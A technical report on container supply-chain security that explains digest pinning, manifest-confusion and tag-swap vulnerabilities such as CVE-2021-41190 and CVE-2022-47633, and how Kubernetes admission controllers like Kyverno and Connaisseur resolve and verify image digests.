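In November 2021, the Open Container Initiative disclosed CVE-2021-41190, a flaw that let the same bytes be read as either a manifest or an index. The hash function worked correctly, but the hash didn't cover the document's type. Docker Scout's *CVE-2021-41190* explains that clients relied on `Content-Type`, a header that the registry sends with the document, to determine the type.

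A manifest has a list called `layers`, and an index has a list called `manifests`. An attacker could write one document that contained both, with harmless files under `layers` and a malicious image under `manifests`. If the attacker also controlled the registry, the attack could proceed like this:

1. The scanner requests the document by digest. The registry sends it with a header that declares a manifest. The scanner reads `layers`, finds nothing wrong and approves the digest.
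2. The node requests the same digest. The registry sends the same bytes with a header that declares an index.
3. The node hashes the bytes and finds that they match. It then reads `manifests`, chooses the malicious image for its platform and runs it.

deps.dev's containerd advisory, *Ambiguous OCI manifest parsing*, calls the digest alone "insufficient to unambiguously identify the content of the image".

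*CVE-2021-41190 OCI distribution and image spec* (Batts, 2021) announced revised versions of both standards. The image standard now recommends a `mediaType` field inside the document, where the hash covers it. A client that pushes a document with this field must declare the same type in the header, and a client that pulls one should reject it if the two types differ. Because the field is only recommended, an attacker could leave it out.

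The runtimes' own fixes don't depend on the field. From versions 1.4.12 and 1.5.8, containerd rejects a manifest that contains `manifests` and an index that contains `layers`. Docker Engine has done the same since version 20.10.11, according to OSV's *GHSA-xmmx-7jpf-fx42*. A node running one of these versions rejects the mixed document under either header, regardless of how the scanner read it.

Batts rated the flaw as moderate, while Ubuntu's *CVE-2021-41190* (2021) scores it 3.0 out of 10, or low. Low scores are reasonable for most users, who trust their registry, but they understate the problem for someone who pins digests to protect against a hostile registry, because that registry could change the header.

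### What a digest does not tell you

The malicious KICS and Trivy images had valid digests, so every hash would have matched when a node pulled them. A digest only identifies an image's content. An operator needs a signature or some other trusted record to find out who published the image, and someone has to examine it to judge whether it is safe.

A digest also doesn't identify the source code that produced the image. In principle, an outsider could rebuild the image from its source and compare digests. *It's Not Just Timestamps* (Solarin, 2026) tested how often this could work, using a sample of 2,000 GitHub repositories. Each had at least five stars and a recently changed Dockerfile, the file of instructions for building an image. Solarin could build an image from 1,123 of them, and built each image twice with the same tools.

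| Result of the two builds | Repositories | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same digest without changes | 30 | 2.7% |
| Same digest after fixing timestamps in the build tool | 209 | 18.6% |
| Different digests even then | 884 | 78.7% |

The remaining differences included system logs, leftover caches and compiled files. Both builds ran on the same platform, so an outsider who rebuilds months later on another machine would probably do worse. Solarin also rebuilt an official image for the Go programming language from its published Dockerfile. Two of the image's five layers differed from the original, one by nine bytes.

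A rebuilt image can have a different digest from the original even when its software is the same. *Docker Does Not Guarantee Reproducibility* (Malka, Zacchiroli and Zimmermann, 2026) distinguishes identical rebuilds from functionally equivalent ones, which have the same components at the same versions. Comparing digests detects only identical rebuilds. For most images, the practical link between a digest and its source is a signed build record, which is only as trustworthy as the system that produced it.

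### Missed security fixes

A pinned job always runs the same code, including any vulnerabilities found after the approval. A build pinned to an old base image misses the fixes that publishers deliver by moving a tag such as `alpine:3.21`. This is the main argument against pinning, and it applies to most images that stay in use for long.

However, the advantage of tags is smaller than it looks, because a moved tag doesn't update a container that is already running and brings no fix until the publisher rebuilds the image. *On The Relation Between Outdated Docker Containers, Severity Vulnerabilities and Bugs* (Zerouali, Mens and colleagues, 2018) covers 7,380 images on Docker Hub based on Debian, a Linux system. More than half had gone at least four months without an update. Packages in an image don't change until someone rebuilds it, so a user who followed those tags would also have run old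 software. The figures are eight years old, and popular publishers may rebuild more often now.

Moving quickly to new versions has its own risk. Datadog's *State of DevSecOps* found that 87% of organisations had at least one exploitable vulnerability in deployed services, and that organisations often adopt new library versions as soon as they appear, which exposes them to malicious releases. Users who followed `latest` in the Trivy and KICS repositories took that risk without deciding to.

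An organisation can pin its images and still receive fixes if it reviews each new digest as a change. It then decides when to update, but a person or program has to check for new images.

### Update bots

An update bot is a program that looks for new versions of the software a project uses and proposes changes to the project's files. Renovate and Dependabot are two common ones, and both can handle container images. For a job file that contains `train:v12@sha256:4f9c…`, a bot typically works as follows:

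1. On a schedule, it asks the registry which digest `v12` points to.
2. It compares the answer with the digest in the file.
3. If they differ, it opens a change request that replaces the old digest with the new one.
4. Automated tests and scans run on the new image.
5. A person approves or rejects the change, and the old digest stays in use until then.

The bot uses the tag beside the digest to identify which series of images to follow. It can also record when each digest first appeared, information that a plain tag doesn't provide.

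But the bot gets its new digest by resolving a tag, so an attacker who moves the tag can get a malicious digest into the proposal. The reviewer sees one 64-character string replaced by another. Pinning helps here only if the reviewer or an automated check examines the image behind the new digest. A rule that merges every proposal whose tests pass would have let in the malicious KICS images if the tests checked only that the scanner worked.

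A waiting period helps against attacks that defenders discover quickly. According to Checkmarx's timeline, the malicious KICS image was available for 28 minutes, so a bot that waited a day and then resolved the tag again would have found the good image restored. The Trivy attackers moved `latest` repeatedly over four days, so a one-day wait might not have been enough, but a week would have been. The bot should restart the wait whenever the digest changes. Otherwise, an attacker could replace an old, harmless candidate just before it becomes eligible.

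Waiting also delays security fixes, and attackers can exploit a published vulnerability in the meantime. A sensible compromise is to wait several days by default but let the security team approve an urgent fix sooner after checking the image by hand.

The number of proposals can become a problem too, since routine rebuilds usually produce new digests even if nothing important changed. A laboratory that pins 30 images, each rebuilt weekly, would receive about 30 proposals a week. Reviewers who see that many unreadable strings change may start approving the proposals without looking. A list of the packages that differ between the old and new images would give them something to review, and the bot could group images that differ only in timestamps.

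### Deleted images

After `v12` moves to a new build, the old manifest may have no tag. Many operators configure their registries to delete untagged manifests after a while, because GPU images are large. A job pinned to a deleted digest fails when a node without a copy tries to pull it. The failure is safer than running an unapproved image, but it can waste an expensive GPU reservation.

The failure may come long after the job starts. Suppose the registry deletes manifests that have had no tag for 30 days, and a training run lasts three months. If a node fails in the second month, its replacement has to pull the image again, and the image may have been deleted. The retention period therefore has to cover the longest queue wait, the longest run and any restarts, as well as the time during which the team might want to roll back.

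One way to keep approved images available is to give each one an extra tag that nobody reuses, such as one based on the build number, and exempt those tags from deletion. Another is to copy approved images to a separate repository with its own deletion rules. Neither method changes which image the job runs, since the job still uses the digest.

The manifests inside an image index often have no tags of their own, so a clean-up script that looks only at tags may delete an `arm64` manifest that a tagged index still needs. Containers would then start on the x86 nodes but fail on the Grace nodes. Signatures and scan reports that refer to an image through the `subject` field can also be untagged, and if the script deletes them, a policy that requires them would block the image. Operators should test a clean-up rule on a signed, multi-platform image before turning it on.

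### Copies with a different digest

Copying an image to another registry preserves its digest if the tool copies every document and layer byte for byte. Some tools change the compression, which changes the digest. The Open Container Initiative allows layers compressed with gzip, the usual choice, and recommends support for zstd, a newer format. Zstd is faster to unpack, so an operator may have good reason to convert images of several gigabytes.

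Suppose an operator converts `train:v12` from gzip to zstd while copying it to a new registry. The files inside the layers stay the same, and so do the DiffIDs, because DiffIDs are computed from the uncompressed archives. The configuration can also stay the same, so some tools will show the same image ID. But the bytes of each compressed layer change, so its digest changes too. The manifest lists the layer digests, so its own digest changes, and so does the digest of the index. A job pinned to the old digest can't find the image in the new registry, and the old signature doesn't apply to the converted copy.

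Converting the image before the review is safer, because the approval and signature then refer to the final digest. If the conversion must happen later, a program can compare the DiffIDs and configuration of the two versions to confirm that their content matches. The security team can then approve the new digest. A tool that copies only the image for its own machine's platform causes a similar problem, because it leaves out the index that the job's digest identifies.

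### Writing and reading digests

A developer can choose the name `v12` before building the image, but the digest doesn't exist until the build finishes. Google Cloud's *Using container image digests in Kubernetes manifests* describes this as a drawback of digests, because the job files need updating after every build, and recommends several tools for updating them.

Skaffold, one of these tools, can avoid an extra lookup by saving an image's digest to a file when it builds and pushes the image. A later command reads that file and writes the full image name, including tag and digest, into the job description. With the right setting, this command uses the saved digest instead of querying the registry, so moving the tag after the build has no effect.

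Other tools start from a tag and resolve it to a digest when they prepare or deploy the job. This protects the job if the tag later moves, but the lookup may return a different image from the one the developer tested. Google Cloud warns about this for its own tool, gke-deploy, which can resolve the tag and deploy in one command. For production, it recommends generating the job description and applying it in separate steps, so that the team can review a file that already contains the digest. Some clusters replace the tag with a digest automatically at admission, which saves developers work but delays the first lookup until after they submit the job.

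People also can't tell from a digest like `sha256:4f9c…` which version of a training image it identifies, or whether it is newer than another digest. Keeping the tag beside the digest solves most of this, as long as the tag is right. If a developer updates the digest but forgets the tag, the job could appear to run `v12` while actually running `v14`, and the mistake may go unnoticed for months because the job still starts normally.

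An automated check can resolve the tag when someone changes the line and report a mismatch. It should run only then, because a publisher may later move the tag for good reasons, and a repeated check would raise false alarms about a job that is working as intended.

### How many organisations pin

Good figures for image digests are hard to find. The closest recent ones concern GitHub Actions, the reusable steps in automated builds. Developers can refer to an action by a movable Git tag or by the hash of a specific commit, much like the choice between an image tag and a digest. Help Net Security's *Your dependencies are 278 days out of date*, which covers Datadog's 2026 findings, reports that 71% of organisations never pin any of their actions by hash and that 80% use at least one unpinned action that GitHub doesn't manage.

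Older research on Dockerfiles measured a weaker form of pinning than digests. Rosa, Scalabrino and Oliveto (2022), in *Fixing Dockerfile Smells*, report that missing version numbers were the most common fault in a collection of 9.4 million Dockerfiles from 2013 to 2020. The tool behind that result requires a base image to have an explicit tag, so it accepts `ubuntu:20.04` as pinned. Rosa and colleagues note that only a digest identifies an image uniquely, but their proposed repair still adds a tag.

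The share of organisations that pin images by digest could be higher or lower than the figure for GitHub Actions. A developer has to edit a build file to pin an action, while a cluster operator can add digests to everyone's jobs with one admission controller. Surveys of source files would miss those digests, because they appear only in the jobs the cluster stores.

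## How admission controllers replace tags with digests

An admission controller can pin images for people who never write a digest themselves. A researcher submits a job that names `registry.lab.example/train:v12`, and the controller adds the digest before the API server stores the job. If the tag moves afterwards, the job still runs the same image. The protection depends on whether the controller also checks the digest it adds, and on which parts of a request its rules cover.

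### One request, step by step

Most of these controllers are webhooks, separate programs that the API server calls over HTTPS while a request waits. A mutating webhook can change the request. A validating webhook can only accept or refuse it, and the API server calls validating webhooks after all the mutating ones. The job submitted at 10:00 would go through these steps:

1. The API server confirms the researcher's identity and permission to create the job, then sends the job description to the mutating webhook.
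2. The webhook finds the image name in the description and queries the registry for the digest of `v12`. The registry returns `sha256:4f9c…`.
3. The webhook uses this digest, not the tag, to fetch the signature or signed scan report attached to the image. It verifies the signature with a key that the operator trusts.
4. If the check fails, the webhook refuses the request and the researcher gets an error. If it passes, the webhook returns a patch, which is a short list of edits to the description.
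5. The API server applies the patch and calls any remaining mutating webhooks.
6. A validating step reads the finished description and refuses it if any image still lacks a digest.
7. The API server stores the job.

The researcher's file contains this line:

```yaml
image: registry.lab.example/train:v12
```

After the patch, the API server stores this one:

```yaml
image: registry.lab.example/train:v12@sha256:4f9c…
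```

Kubernetes gives a webhook at most 30 seconds to respond, which is often too little time to download and scan a GPU image of several gigabytes. In step 3 the webhook therefore looks for the result of an earlier scan.

Step 6 matters because other mutating webhooks may add containers, such as a logging helper in every pod. Chainguard warns that the order of mutating webhooks is undefined, so another webhook may add a container with an unpinned image after the pinning webhook has finished. Kubernetes can call the pinning webhook again when another webhook changes the object, but this adds registry lookups. A validating check at the end catches unpinned images regardless of the order.

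Kyverno, an open-source policy engine, follows this sequence. Kyverno's *Verify Images* explains that the engine verifies and rewrites images after its other mutating rules run, so those rules can first redirect an image name to, for example, an internal registry. In the validating phase, Kyverno checks that each image has a digest and that the object has an annotation marking the image as verified. Kyverno's *Sigstore* shows the results for three tags of a test image. The pod with the signed image starts, and its image field contains a digest. Kyverno rejects the unsigned image with the error "signature not found" and rejects an image signed with someone else's key with the error "invalid signature".

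### Resolve once, check that digest, write that digest

If the webhook does all of this but doesn't return the patch, and the cluster accepts tags, the time-of-check gap remains. The stored description still contains only `v12`, so the nodes resolve the tag again at 22:00.

A second check when Kubernetes creates the pods would shorten the gap from hours to perhaps a minute, but the node would still do its own tag lookup afterwards.

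The controller has to resolve the tag once, check the resulting digest, and write that same digest into the job. If it resolves the tag again for the patch, it can write a digest that it never checked. Kyverno (2022) fixed a fault of this kind.

This procedure protects the job only after the lookup. If a colleague pushes a new build to `v12` at 09:30, between the review and the submission, a controller that only adds digests will pin the job to the new build. All 64 nodes will then run the same unreviewed image.

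A signature check can prevent this if the security team signs each digest it approves with a key that it uses for nothing else. If the build system signs every image automatically, the 09:30 build also has a valid signature and passes. Even with a separate approval key, an attacker with push access can point `v12` back to an older image that the team once approved. That image's signature is still valid, so it passes unless the policy also limits the age or version of the image.

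### What each tool does with a tag

k8s-digester, a small open-source tool from Google, adds digests without checking the images. Google notes in its description that it isn't an officially supported product. The tool keeps the tag beside the digest. If the tag points to an image index, it writes the digest of the index, so the laboratory's job could still run on both x86 and Grace nodes. It is a reasonable choice if another component checks the images, or if the operator only wants every pod of a job to run the same build.

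Kyverno has three relevant settings, all on by default in its older `verifyImages` rules. `mutateDigest` adds the digest, `verifyDigest` rejects images without one, and `required` rejects images that aren't marked as verified. If an operator turns off only `mutateDigest`, the cluster rejects images that have only a tag. Turning off `verifyDigest` as well leads to the incomplete check described above, in which Kyverno approves a tag and the node resolves it again.

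Kyverno (2026) deprecated `ClusterPolicy`, the object that contains these older rules, in version 1.19 and plans to remove it in 1.20, which Kyverno's *Releases* lists under November 2026. ImageValidatingPolicy, a policy type that Kyverno introduced in version 1.14, replaces `verifyImages` and has settings with the same three names.

The 1.19 announcement promises "full feature parity" between the old and new policy types, but Kyverno's *ImageValidatingPolicy* lists several gaps in how the new type logs in to registries. Since version 1.18, `verifyImages` rules can use the registry credentials that a pod already carries. The new type can't, and it can read credentials only from Kyverno's own namespace (a namespace is a named section of a cluster, often one per team). A laboratory with a private registry could therefore translate its policy correctly and still have every job refused, because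 Kyverno lacks permission to read the images. If an upgrade instead removed the old policy, tags would pass unchanged and produce no error. An operator can check for this after any upgrade by submitting a test pod with a tag and reading back its image field.

The Sigstore project, which develops open-source signing tools, also makes an admission controller called policy-controller. According to Sigstore's *Kubernetes Policy Controller*, it resolves the tag, finds every policy that applies to the image, and requires at least one valid signature or attestation (a signed statement about the image) for each policy. By default it rejects an image that no policy covers. This is safer because it blocks images from a new repository until someone writes a policy for it.

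Connaisseur, another open-source controller, looks for a signed digest that corresponds to the tag and writes that digest into the request. According to its documentation, it denies the whole request if any image has no such digest. One signing system it supports is Docker Content Trust, in which the publisher signs the link between a tag and a digest. Unlike a signature on the digest alone, this prevents an attacker who can push to the registry but doesn't have the signing key from choosing a new digest for `v12`, even before the researcher submits the job.

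Other systems leave pinning to the user. Binary Authorization, a Google Cloud service, admits an image if someone has signed an approval for its digest, so a cluster that requires such approvals can't accept a bare tag. Google suggests running k8s-digester alongside it so that users don't have to look up digests themselves.

Kubernetes also has a built-in ImagePolicyWebhook, which sends the image names in a pod to an outside service for approval or refusal. It can't change the names. GoLinuxCloud's *Allow Trusted Images with ImagePolicyWebhook* tests it on Kubernetes 1.36.3 with a service that requires a full digest. The service refuses `registry.k8s.io/pause:3.10` and admits the same repository with a digest. This set-up closes the gap without changing any names because the service approves only images specified by digest.

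The table compares these systems. The Kyverno version comes from Ferris's *Kyverno 1.19.1 Namespace Clamp Bypass Reaches Cluster Admin* (2026). The dates for policy-controller and Connaisseur come from Sigstore's *Policy Controller* (2025) and Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects.

| System | What it does with a tag | What it checks | Version or status |
|---|---|---|---|
| k8s-digester | Adds the digest | Nothing | 0.1.13 in July 2024, without official support |
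| Kyverno | Adds the digest or refuses the tag, depending on settings | Signatures and attestations | 1.19.2 in early November 2026 |
| Sigstore policy-controller | Adds the digest | Signatures and attestations | In development, with at least one version since July 2025 |
| Connaisseur | Replaces it with a signed digest | Signatures | Developers changed the code as recently as November 2025 |
| Binary Authorization | Refuses it if the policy requires approvals | Signed approvals | Google Cloud runs the service |
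| ImagePolicyWebhook | Refuses it if the outside service does | Whatever the outside service checks | Part of Kubernetes, with an interface still labelled alpha |

Among the options for a new cluster with signed images, Kyverno's newer policy type has the clearest signs of active maintenance, but it needs frequent upgrades because the project supports each minor version for only about three months.

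### Rules in the API server's own language

Kubernetes can also enforce simple rules without a webhook. The operator writes an expression in CEL (Common Expression Language), and the API server evaluates it for each request. This one requires every main container's image name to end in a full digest:

```
object.spec.containers.all(c, c.image.matches('@sha256:[0-9a-f]{64}$'))
```

The API server evaluates the expression using the submitted object and other data it already has. The built-in language has no function for contacting a registry. Expressions run inside the API server while a request waits, so a call to a slow registry could hold up the whole cluster. The expression can therefore check whether an image name contains a digest, but it can't look up which digest the tag `v12` points to.

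Built-in policies that modify objects have the same limitation. They could write a digest into the image field but cannot look up the right one. An operator could get around this by keeping a list of approved tags and digests in the cluster and giving it to the policy as a parameter. The build system would have to update the list, and anyone who could edit the list could choose which images run.

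Policy engines can add functions to CEL because they evaluate it in their own programs. Kyverno adds functions such as `verifyImageSignatures`, which fetches and checks signatures. SUSE's *Sigstore host capabilities* describes a similar extension for the policy engine Kubewarden. A CEL rule copied from one of these engines won't necessarily work as a built-in policy, even though the language looks the same.

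A rule that checks only the form of an image name also can't verify that the digest is the right one. GoLinuxCloud warns that if someone copies the wrong hash into a pod, the pod can pass admission, but the node then fails to pull the image. A malicious image's digest would pass too, and that image would start normally. The built-in rule is still a good final check after a webhook because it doesn't depend on another service running.

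### Every place a pod can name an image

A pod can name images in four places, and a policy that overlooks one of them leaves a tag for the node to resolve.

| Field | Use | How a policy can miss it |
|---|---|---|
| `spec.containers` | The main program and its helpers | A webhook adds a helper after the pinning step |
| `spec.initContainers` | Set-up work before the main program starts | The rule loops over `spec.containers` only |
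| `spec.ephemeralContainers` | Debugging tools that someone adds to a running pod | The webhook's settings list `pods` but not `pods/ephemeralcontainers` |
| `spec.volumes[].image.reference` | Files from an image, mounted as a read-only volume | The policy examines containers only |

Init containers are easy to overlook, but in training jobs they often download data or prepare a shared directory. A malicious one could change the files that the pinned training container later reads. Kyverno's sample policy *Resolve Image to Digest* loops over `spec.containers`, so init containers keep their tags. k8s-digester covers both regular and init containers, but its description doesn't mention ephemeral containers or image volumes.

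Image volumes let a team package model weights separately from code and mount them in the training or serving container. Replacing the weights can change a model's behaviour as much as replacing the program. ImagePolicyWebhook receives only the image names for main, init and ephemeral containers, so it doesn't check tags in image volumes. A built-in CEL rule can check them because the volume field is part of the pod's description.

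The safest way to find such omissions is to submit a test pod for each field, using a tag the policy should replace or refuse. Kyverno's examples verify `images.containers`, which the documentation describes as all container images in the resource. A test pod with an unsigned init container would show whether `images.containers` includes init containers in the installed version.

Coverage also depends on which operations the policy applies to. Kubernetes lets users change a container's image in an existing pod, and the kubelet then restarts the container with the new image. If the policy applies only when someone creates a pod, a user can submit a pinned image and later change the field to a tag or another image. Several of Kyverno's examples list only `CREATE`, while others on the same page list `CREATE` and `UPDATE`. A policy copied from these examples needs both operations to cover image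 changes. Connaisseur's webhook handles both by default.

The example that requires a vulnerability scan sets `validationActions: [Audit]`, so a policy copied from it will record violations without blocking them. Its `failurePolicy: Fail` setting doesn't change this, because it applies only when the API server can't get an answer from the webhook.

Static pods bypass admission because the kubelet starts them from files on the node. The API server receives only a copy of their description, for display. GoLinuxCloud notes that a digest rule can reject this copy while the pod keeps running, so parts of Kubernetes itself may be missing from the list of pods. Creating a static pod requires control of files on the node, which is more access than a researcher normally has. A check in the container runtime, such as the one that Kubernetes (2023) describes for CRI-O, would also cover these pods.

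### Namespaces that have not opted in

Some tools do nothing in a namespace until someone labels it. k8s-digester requires the label `digest-resolution: enabled`, and policy-controller by default requires `policy.sigstore.dev/include: "true"`. This lets an operator introduce the tool one team at a time. But if a researcher creates a namespace for a new experiment and nobody adds the label, jobs that reference images by tag run there unpinned and without any warning.

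An operator can reverse policy-controller's default so that the tool covers every namespace without an `exclude` label. Sigstore warns that this can cause problems in the namespaces where Kubernetes runs its own components, whose images may match no policy. Red Hat's *The Sigstore Admission Controller* recommends setting the tool to warn about unmatched images in this configuration. That avoids breaking the system components but also admits any image that no policy covers, so it is better as a temporary setting.

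The webhook's own namespace usually needs an exemption too. If the webhook must approve its own pods, the cluster may be unable to restart it after a failure. An attacker who can create pods in an exempt namespace, or change the labels of any namespace, can bypass the check, so the operator should restrict both permissions to administrators.

### When the registry or the webhook fails

If the webhook is down, the API server follows the webhook's `failurePolicy`. Under `Fail` it refuses the request, and under `Ignore` it continues as if the webhook had made no changes. ImagePolicyWebhook has a separate setting, `defaultAllow`. When GoLinuxCloud stopped the checking service and submitted a pod under each value, the API server refused the pod under `false` and created it without a check under `true`.

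If the webhook is running but can't reach the registry, it can refuse the request itself. If it waits too long for the registry, the API server treats the call as failed and applies `failurePolicy`. If that policy is `Ignore`, an attacker who can slow the registry down could get an unpinned, unchecked tag into the cluster. A registry's rate limit could have the same effect. Chainguard notes that a controller that checks each pod separately can exceed the limit by sending dozens or hundreds of requests for one image at once.

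`Fail` is the secure choice, but it can stall long training runs. Suppose one of the laboratory's 64 nodes breaks down while the registry is unreachable. Kubernetes can't create the replacement pod until the webhook finishes its check, even if the new node already has the image, and the other 63 nodes may sit idle. If the job already contains a digest, a tool that only adds digests doesn't need the registry. A signature check normally still does, unless the controller has kept an earlier result.

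Operators who can't accept such interruptions could set the webhook to `Ignore` and add a built-in CEL rule that requires digests. During an outage, the API server would then refuse jobs with tags and admit jobs with digests. Nobody could exploit a moved tag, but an attacker could get an unsigned image admitted by submitting its digest. Whether that risk is acceptable depends on how many people can submit jobs and how much the organisation trusts them.

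### Resolving the tag before submission

The team can also resolve the tag in its build or deployment pipeline, the automated steps that produce the job description. The reviewed file then contains the digest, which removes the gap between the 09:00 review and the 10:00 lookup. Chainguard calls this the most reliable solution.

The pipeline has other advantages. A scan can run longer than the webhook's 30-second limit. The digest can come straight from the build, as it does with Skaffold. The cluster can still read the digest in the job during a registry outage at 10:00. The file's history records which image the team approved and when.

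Google Cloud describes several ways to write the digest:

- ko, a build tool for programs in the Go language, builds and publishes an image, then replaces a placeholder in the job description with its name and digest. No tag lookup takes place.
- kustomize, which adapts job descriptions to different environments, keeps a list of image names and digests in one file. It applies each digest wherever that image appears, so an update changes one line.
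- k8s-digester can run as an ordinary command on a developer's machine or in the pipeline. It resolves the tags in the files and saves the result, using the registry credentials of whoever runs it.

The last method still depends on a tag lookup, so the team should run it before the review and have the reviewer examine the image that the digest in the file identifies.

A pipeline can only pin images in the jobs that pass through it. A researcher with permission to create jobs can submit one directly with a tag, and other webhooks can add helper containers with tags after the pipeline has finished. The admission check is therefore still necessary, but it can be simpler, refusing any tag that the researcher wrote and requiring the security team's signature on each digest. For containers that other webhooks add, the operator can put digests in those webhooks' settings. Google Cloud advises teams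 starting from nothing to use Skaffold in the pipeline and k8s-digester in the cluster. This combination pins every image but doesn't check any of them unless the team adds a signature policy.

Pinning in the pipeline also prevents unintended image changes that rewriting at admission can cause. If the webhook adds the digest, the researcher's file still contains only `v12`, while the cluster stores `v12@sha256:4f9c…`. When someone later resubmits the file to change an unrelated setting, the webhook looks up the tag again. If `v12` has moved by then, a long-running service can switch to a new image even though nobody edited the image line. With the digest in the file, the image changes only when someone edits that line.

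## Faults in the checker: repeated lookups and remembered results

An admission controller can pin a job to an image that never passed its check. In versions 1.8.3 and 1.8.4, Kyverno looked up a tag once to verify the signature and again to get the digest for the job. If the registry returned a different image the second time, an unsigned image could get into a cluster configured to accept only signed ones.

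### Two answers for one tag: CVE-2022-47633

Ben Hirschberg of the security company ARMO found this fault and reported it on 14 December 2022. *CVE-2022-47633* (Hirschberg, 2022) describes the attack as a series of requests and responses. In the table, the attacker controls the registry or a proxy in front of it. Image A has a valid signature, and image B is malicious and unsigned.

| Request | Answer | What happens next |
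|---|---|---|
| Kyverno requests the manifest for `v12` | Manifest of A | Kyverno obtains A's digest |
| Kyverno requests the signature for A's digest | A's signature | The signature is valid, so the check passes |
| Kyverno requests the manifest for `v12` again | Manifest of B | Kyverno writes B's digest into the pod |
| The node requests B's digest | Image B | The hashes match, and B starts |

The attacker doesn't need a signing key, because A and its signature are genuine. An attacker who controls the registry doesn't need careful timing either, because the registry can count requests and send A the first time and B the second. Someone who can only push to an honest registry would have to move the tag in the short interval between the two lookups. A colleague's routine push could also fall in that interval by chance.

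The swap is harder to notice than an ordinary moved tag. The stored pod contains a full digest, so a rule that requires digests accepts it, and the node's hash check succeeds. Nobody signed B, so an operator could discover the swap by using a separate tool to verify the signature for the pod's digest.

pkg.go.dev's *Vulnerability Report* (2022) lists five affected functions, two of which verify attestations. A policy that required a signed scan report was therefore probably vulnerable to the same swap.

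OSV's *GHSA-m3cq-xcx9-3gvm* (2022) gives the flaw a severity score of 8.1 out of 10 (high). Kyverno explains that the attack is rated as complex because the attacker must first control a trusted registry, or a proxy that a job refers to, and then change the answer at the second lookup. With low complexity and everything else unchanged, the score would be 9.8. The score is also based on the attack needing no user action. That fits a compromised registry that the cluster already uses, but Hirschberg's scenario begins with the attacker persuading a user to run an image from a malicious registry or through a malicious proxy.

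Kyverno advised clusters that couldn't upgrade at once to use a policy that accepts images only from trusted registries. Its announcement states that this "would prevent this attack", which is too strong. The policy stops a user from naming the attacker's registry, but it doesn't help if the attacker has taken over a trusted one, which the announcement also mentions as a route. Pinning the image to a digest before submission would have been a better defence, since the attack depends on a tag lookup.

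Kyverno's developers fixed the fault within three days of confirming it and released version 1.8.5 on 21 December. According to Hirschberg, the release ensures that the digest in the job is the one whose signature Kyverno verified. The fault first appeared in version 1.8.3, so clusters lost the protection through an ordinary upgrade.

### A digest the registry could replace: CVE-2023-47630

A year later, Korczynski and Korczynski (2023), auditors from the security firm Ada Logics, reported in *Kyverno 2023 Security Audit Report* that a job could lose its pin at admission even if the user had written the right digest. They traced the fault to the function that fetches an image's manifest. The function passed on whatever the registry returned, without comparing its digest with the one requested. Kyverno then made the returned digest available to policies, which could use it to accept, refuse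 or rewrite a job.

The auditors' example is Kyverno's sample policy for replacing tags with digests. With a compromised registry, the attack would go like this:

1. A user submits a pod that names `train@sha256:4f9c…`.
2. Kyverno requests that digest from the registry.
3. The registry returns the manifest of a different image.
4. Kyverno calculates the other image's digest, and the policy writes it into the pod in place of `4f9c…`.
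5. The node pulls the other image by its own digest, so the node's hash check succeeds.

The published accounts disagree about who was at risk. OSV's *CVE-2023-47630* (2023) exempts users who pull "by digests and from trusted registries", which could suggest that pinning was part of the protection. The project's advisory, which appears in CIRCL's *ghsa-3hfq-cx9j-923w* (2023), doesn't mention digests and exempts anyone who uses trusted registries. Korczynski and Korczynski conclude nearly the opposite of OSV's wording, that the fault affected only users who named images by digest and whose policies relied on the returned digest.

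The auditors' account fits the code better. When a user names a digest, the comparison prevents a substitution, so without it pinned users relied on the registry being honest. Its absence gives an attacker nothing new when a user names a tag, because a hostile registry can already choose the digest.

It is also uncertain whether the attack would have worked in practice. Kyverno fetches manifests with a Google library, and version 0.20.1 of that library makes the comparison itself, in *fetcher.go* (2023). If the version Kyverno used in 2023 did the same, it would have rejected the false manifest before Kyverno's code received it. The audit report doesn't discuss this check or describe a test of the attack. OSV scores the flaw at 7.1 and reports no evidence of exploitation.

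The records are also unclear about what version 1.10.5 changed. OSV lists it as the first fixed version, while the project's advisory lists 1.11.0 in its text and 1.10.5 in its data. The release notes for 1.10.5, reproduced by NewReleases, mention only a fix for a different flaw in Cosign, a signing tool whose code Kyverno uses. Kyverno's notes for 1.10.4 include "backport CVE fixes", so the digest fix may have arrived in that version, although OSV lists it as affected. All supported versions of Kyverno are much newer than these releases.

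The same audit found that a hostile registry could stall or crash Kyverno. On a cluster with `failurePolicy: Ignore`, jobs would then have gone through unchecked. The attacker wouldn't have needed an account on the cluster, because Kyverno contacts the registry itself. In two places Kyverno read a downloaded file into memory without limiting its size, and in two others it worked through a list of attachments without limiting its length. Cosign had a similar fault. Kyverno's developers fixed these faults before the report appeared.

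### The digest of a different image

In March 2022, a user of Connaisseur 2.5.1 reported that pods were receiving the digests of other images. Lightrun's *ImageRef is mutated with the wrong digest* reproduces the report. The user's test system regularly started about 40 pods at once in a new namespace. Some failed because Connaisseur had replaced the tag with the digest of a different repository's image, which the system was deploying at the same time.

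The user suspected an error in how Connaisseur parsed other objects in the same deployment. The reproduced report doesn't confirm this or give another cause. Faults that come and go under load often arise when simultaneous requests share data inside a program, but it is only a guess that this happened here. On 24 March the user wrote that the third release candidate of the next version worked under heavy load.

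These pods failed safely. A node requests a digest from a particular repository, and the repository named in the job didn't contain the other image, so the registry returned "not found". If both images had been in the same repository, the pull would have succeeded and the pod would have started the wrong program. The "not found" error would therefore not protect a laboratory that keeps its training and evaluation images together under `registry.lab.example/train`.

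A GitHub issue describes similar consequences for kyverno-notation-verifier, a separate checker made by Kyverno's main developer. Pods could try to start with the wrong image, and their commands would then probably fail. This failure looks like an ordinary software bug, so an operator should compare the pod's image digest with the approved one before debugging the program.

### Stored verification results

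Verifying a signature takes several requests to the registry, so many controllers cache the result for a while. This saves time when one job creates dozens of pods from the same image, but it can also reopen the time-of-check gap, depending on what the controller stores and which key it uses to look it up.

Kyverno's *Overview* describes a cache that is on by default, holds up to 1,000 entries and keeps each for 60 minutes. It stores only successful checks. The key combines parts of the policy with the image reference as the job gives it, including any tag.

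Suppose Kyverno verifies `train:v12` at 10:00 and a colleague moves the tag to an unsigned build at 10:15. At 10:30 a researcher submits another job that uses `train:v12`, and Kyverno finds its result from 10:00. The outcome depends on where Kyverno gets the digest for the new job.

| Key | Stored value | Result at 10:30 |
|---|---|---|
| Tag | "Passed" | Unsafe if the controller looks up `v12` again, because it writes the unsigned build's digest |
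| Tag | The digest that passed | The job gets the build that passed at 10:00 |
| Digest | "Passed" | The controller looks up `v12`, finds no result for the new digest and checks the new build |

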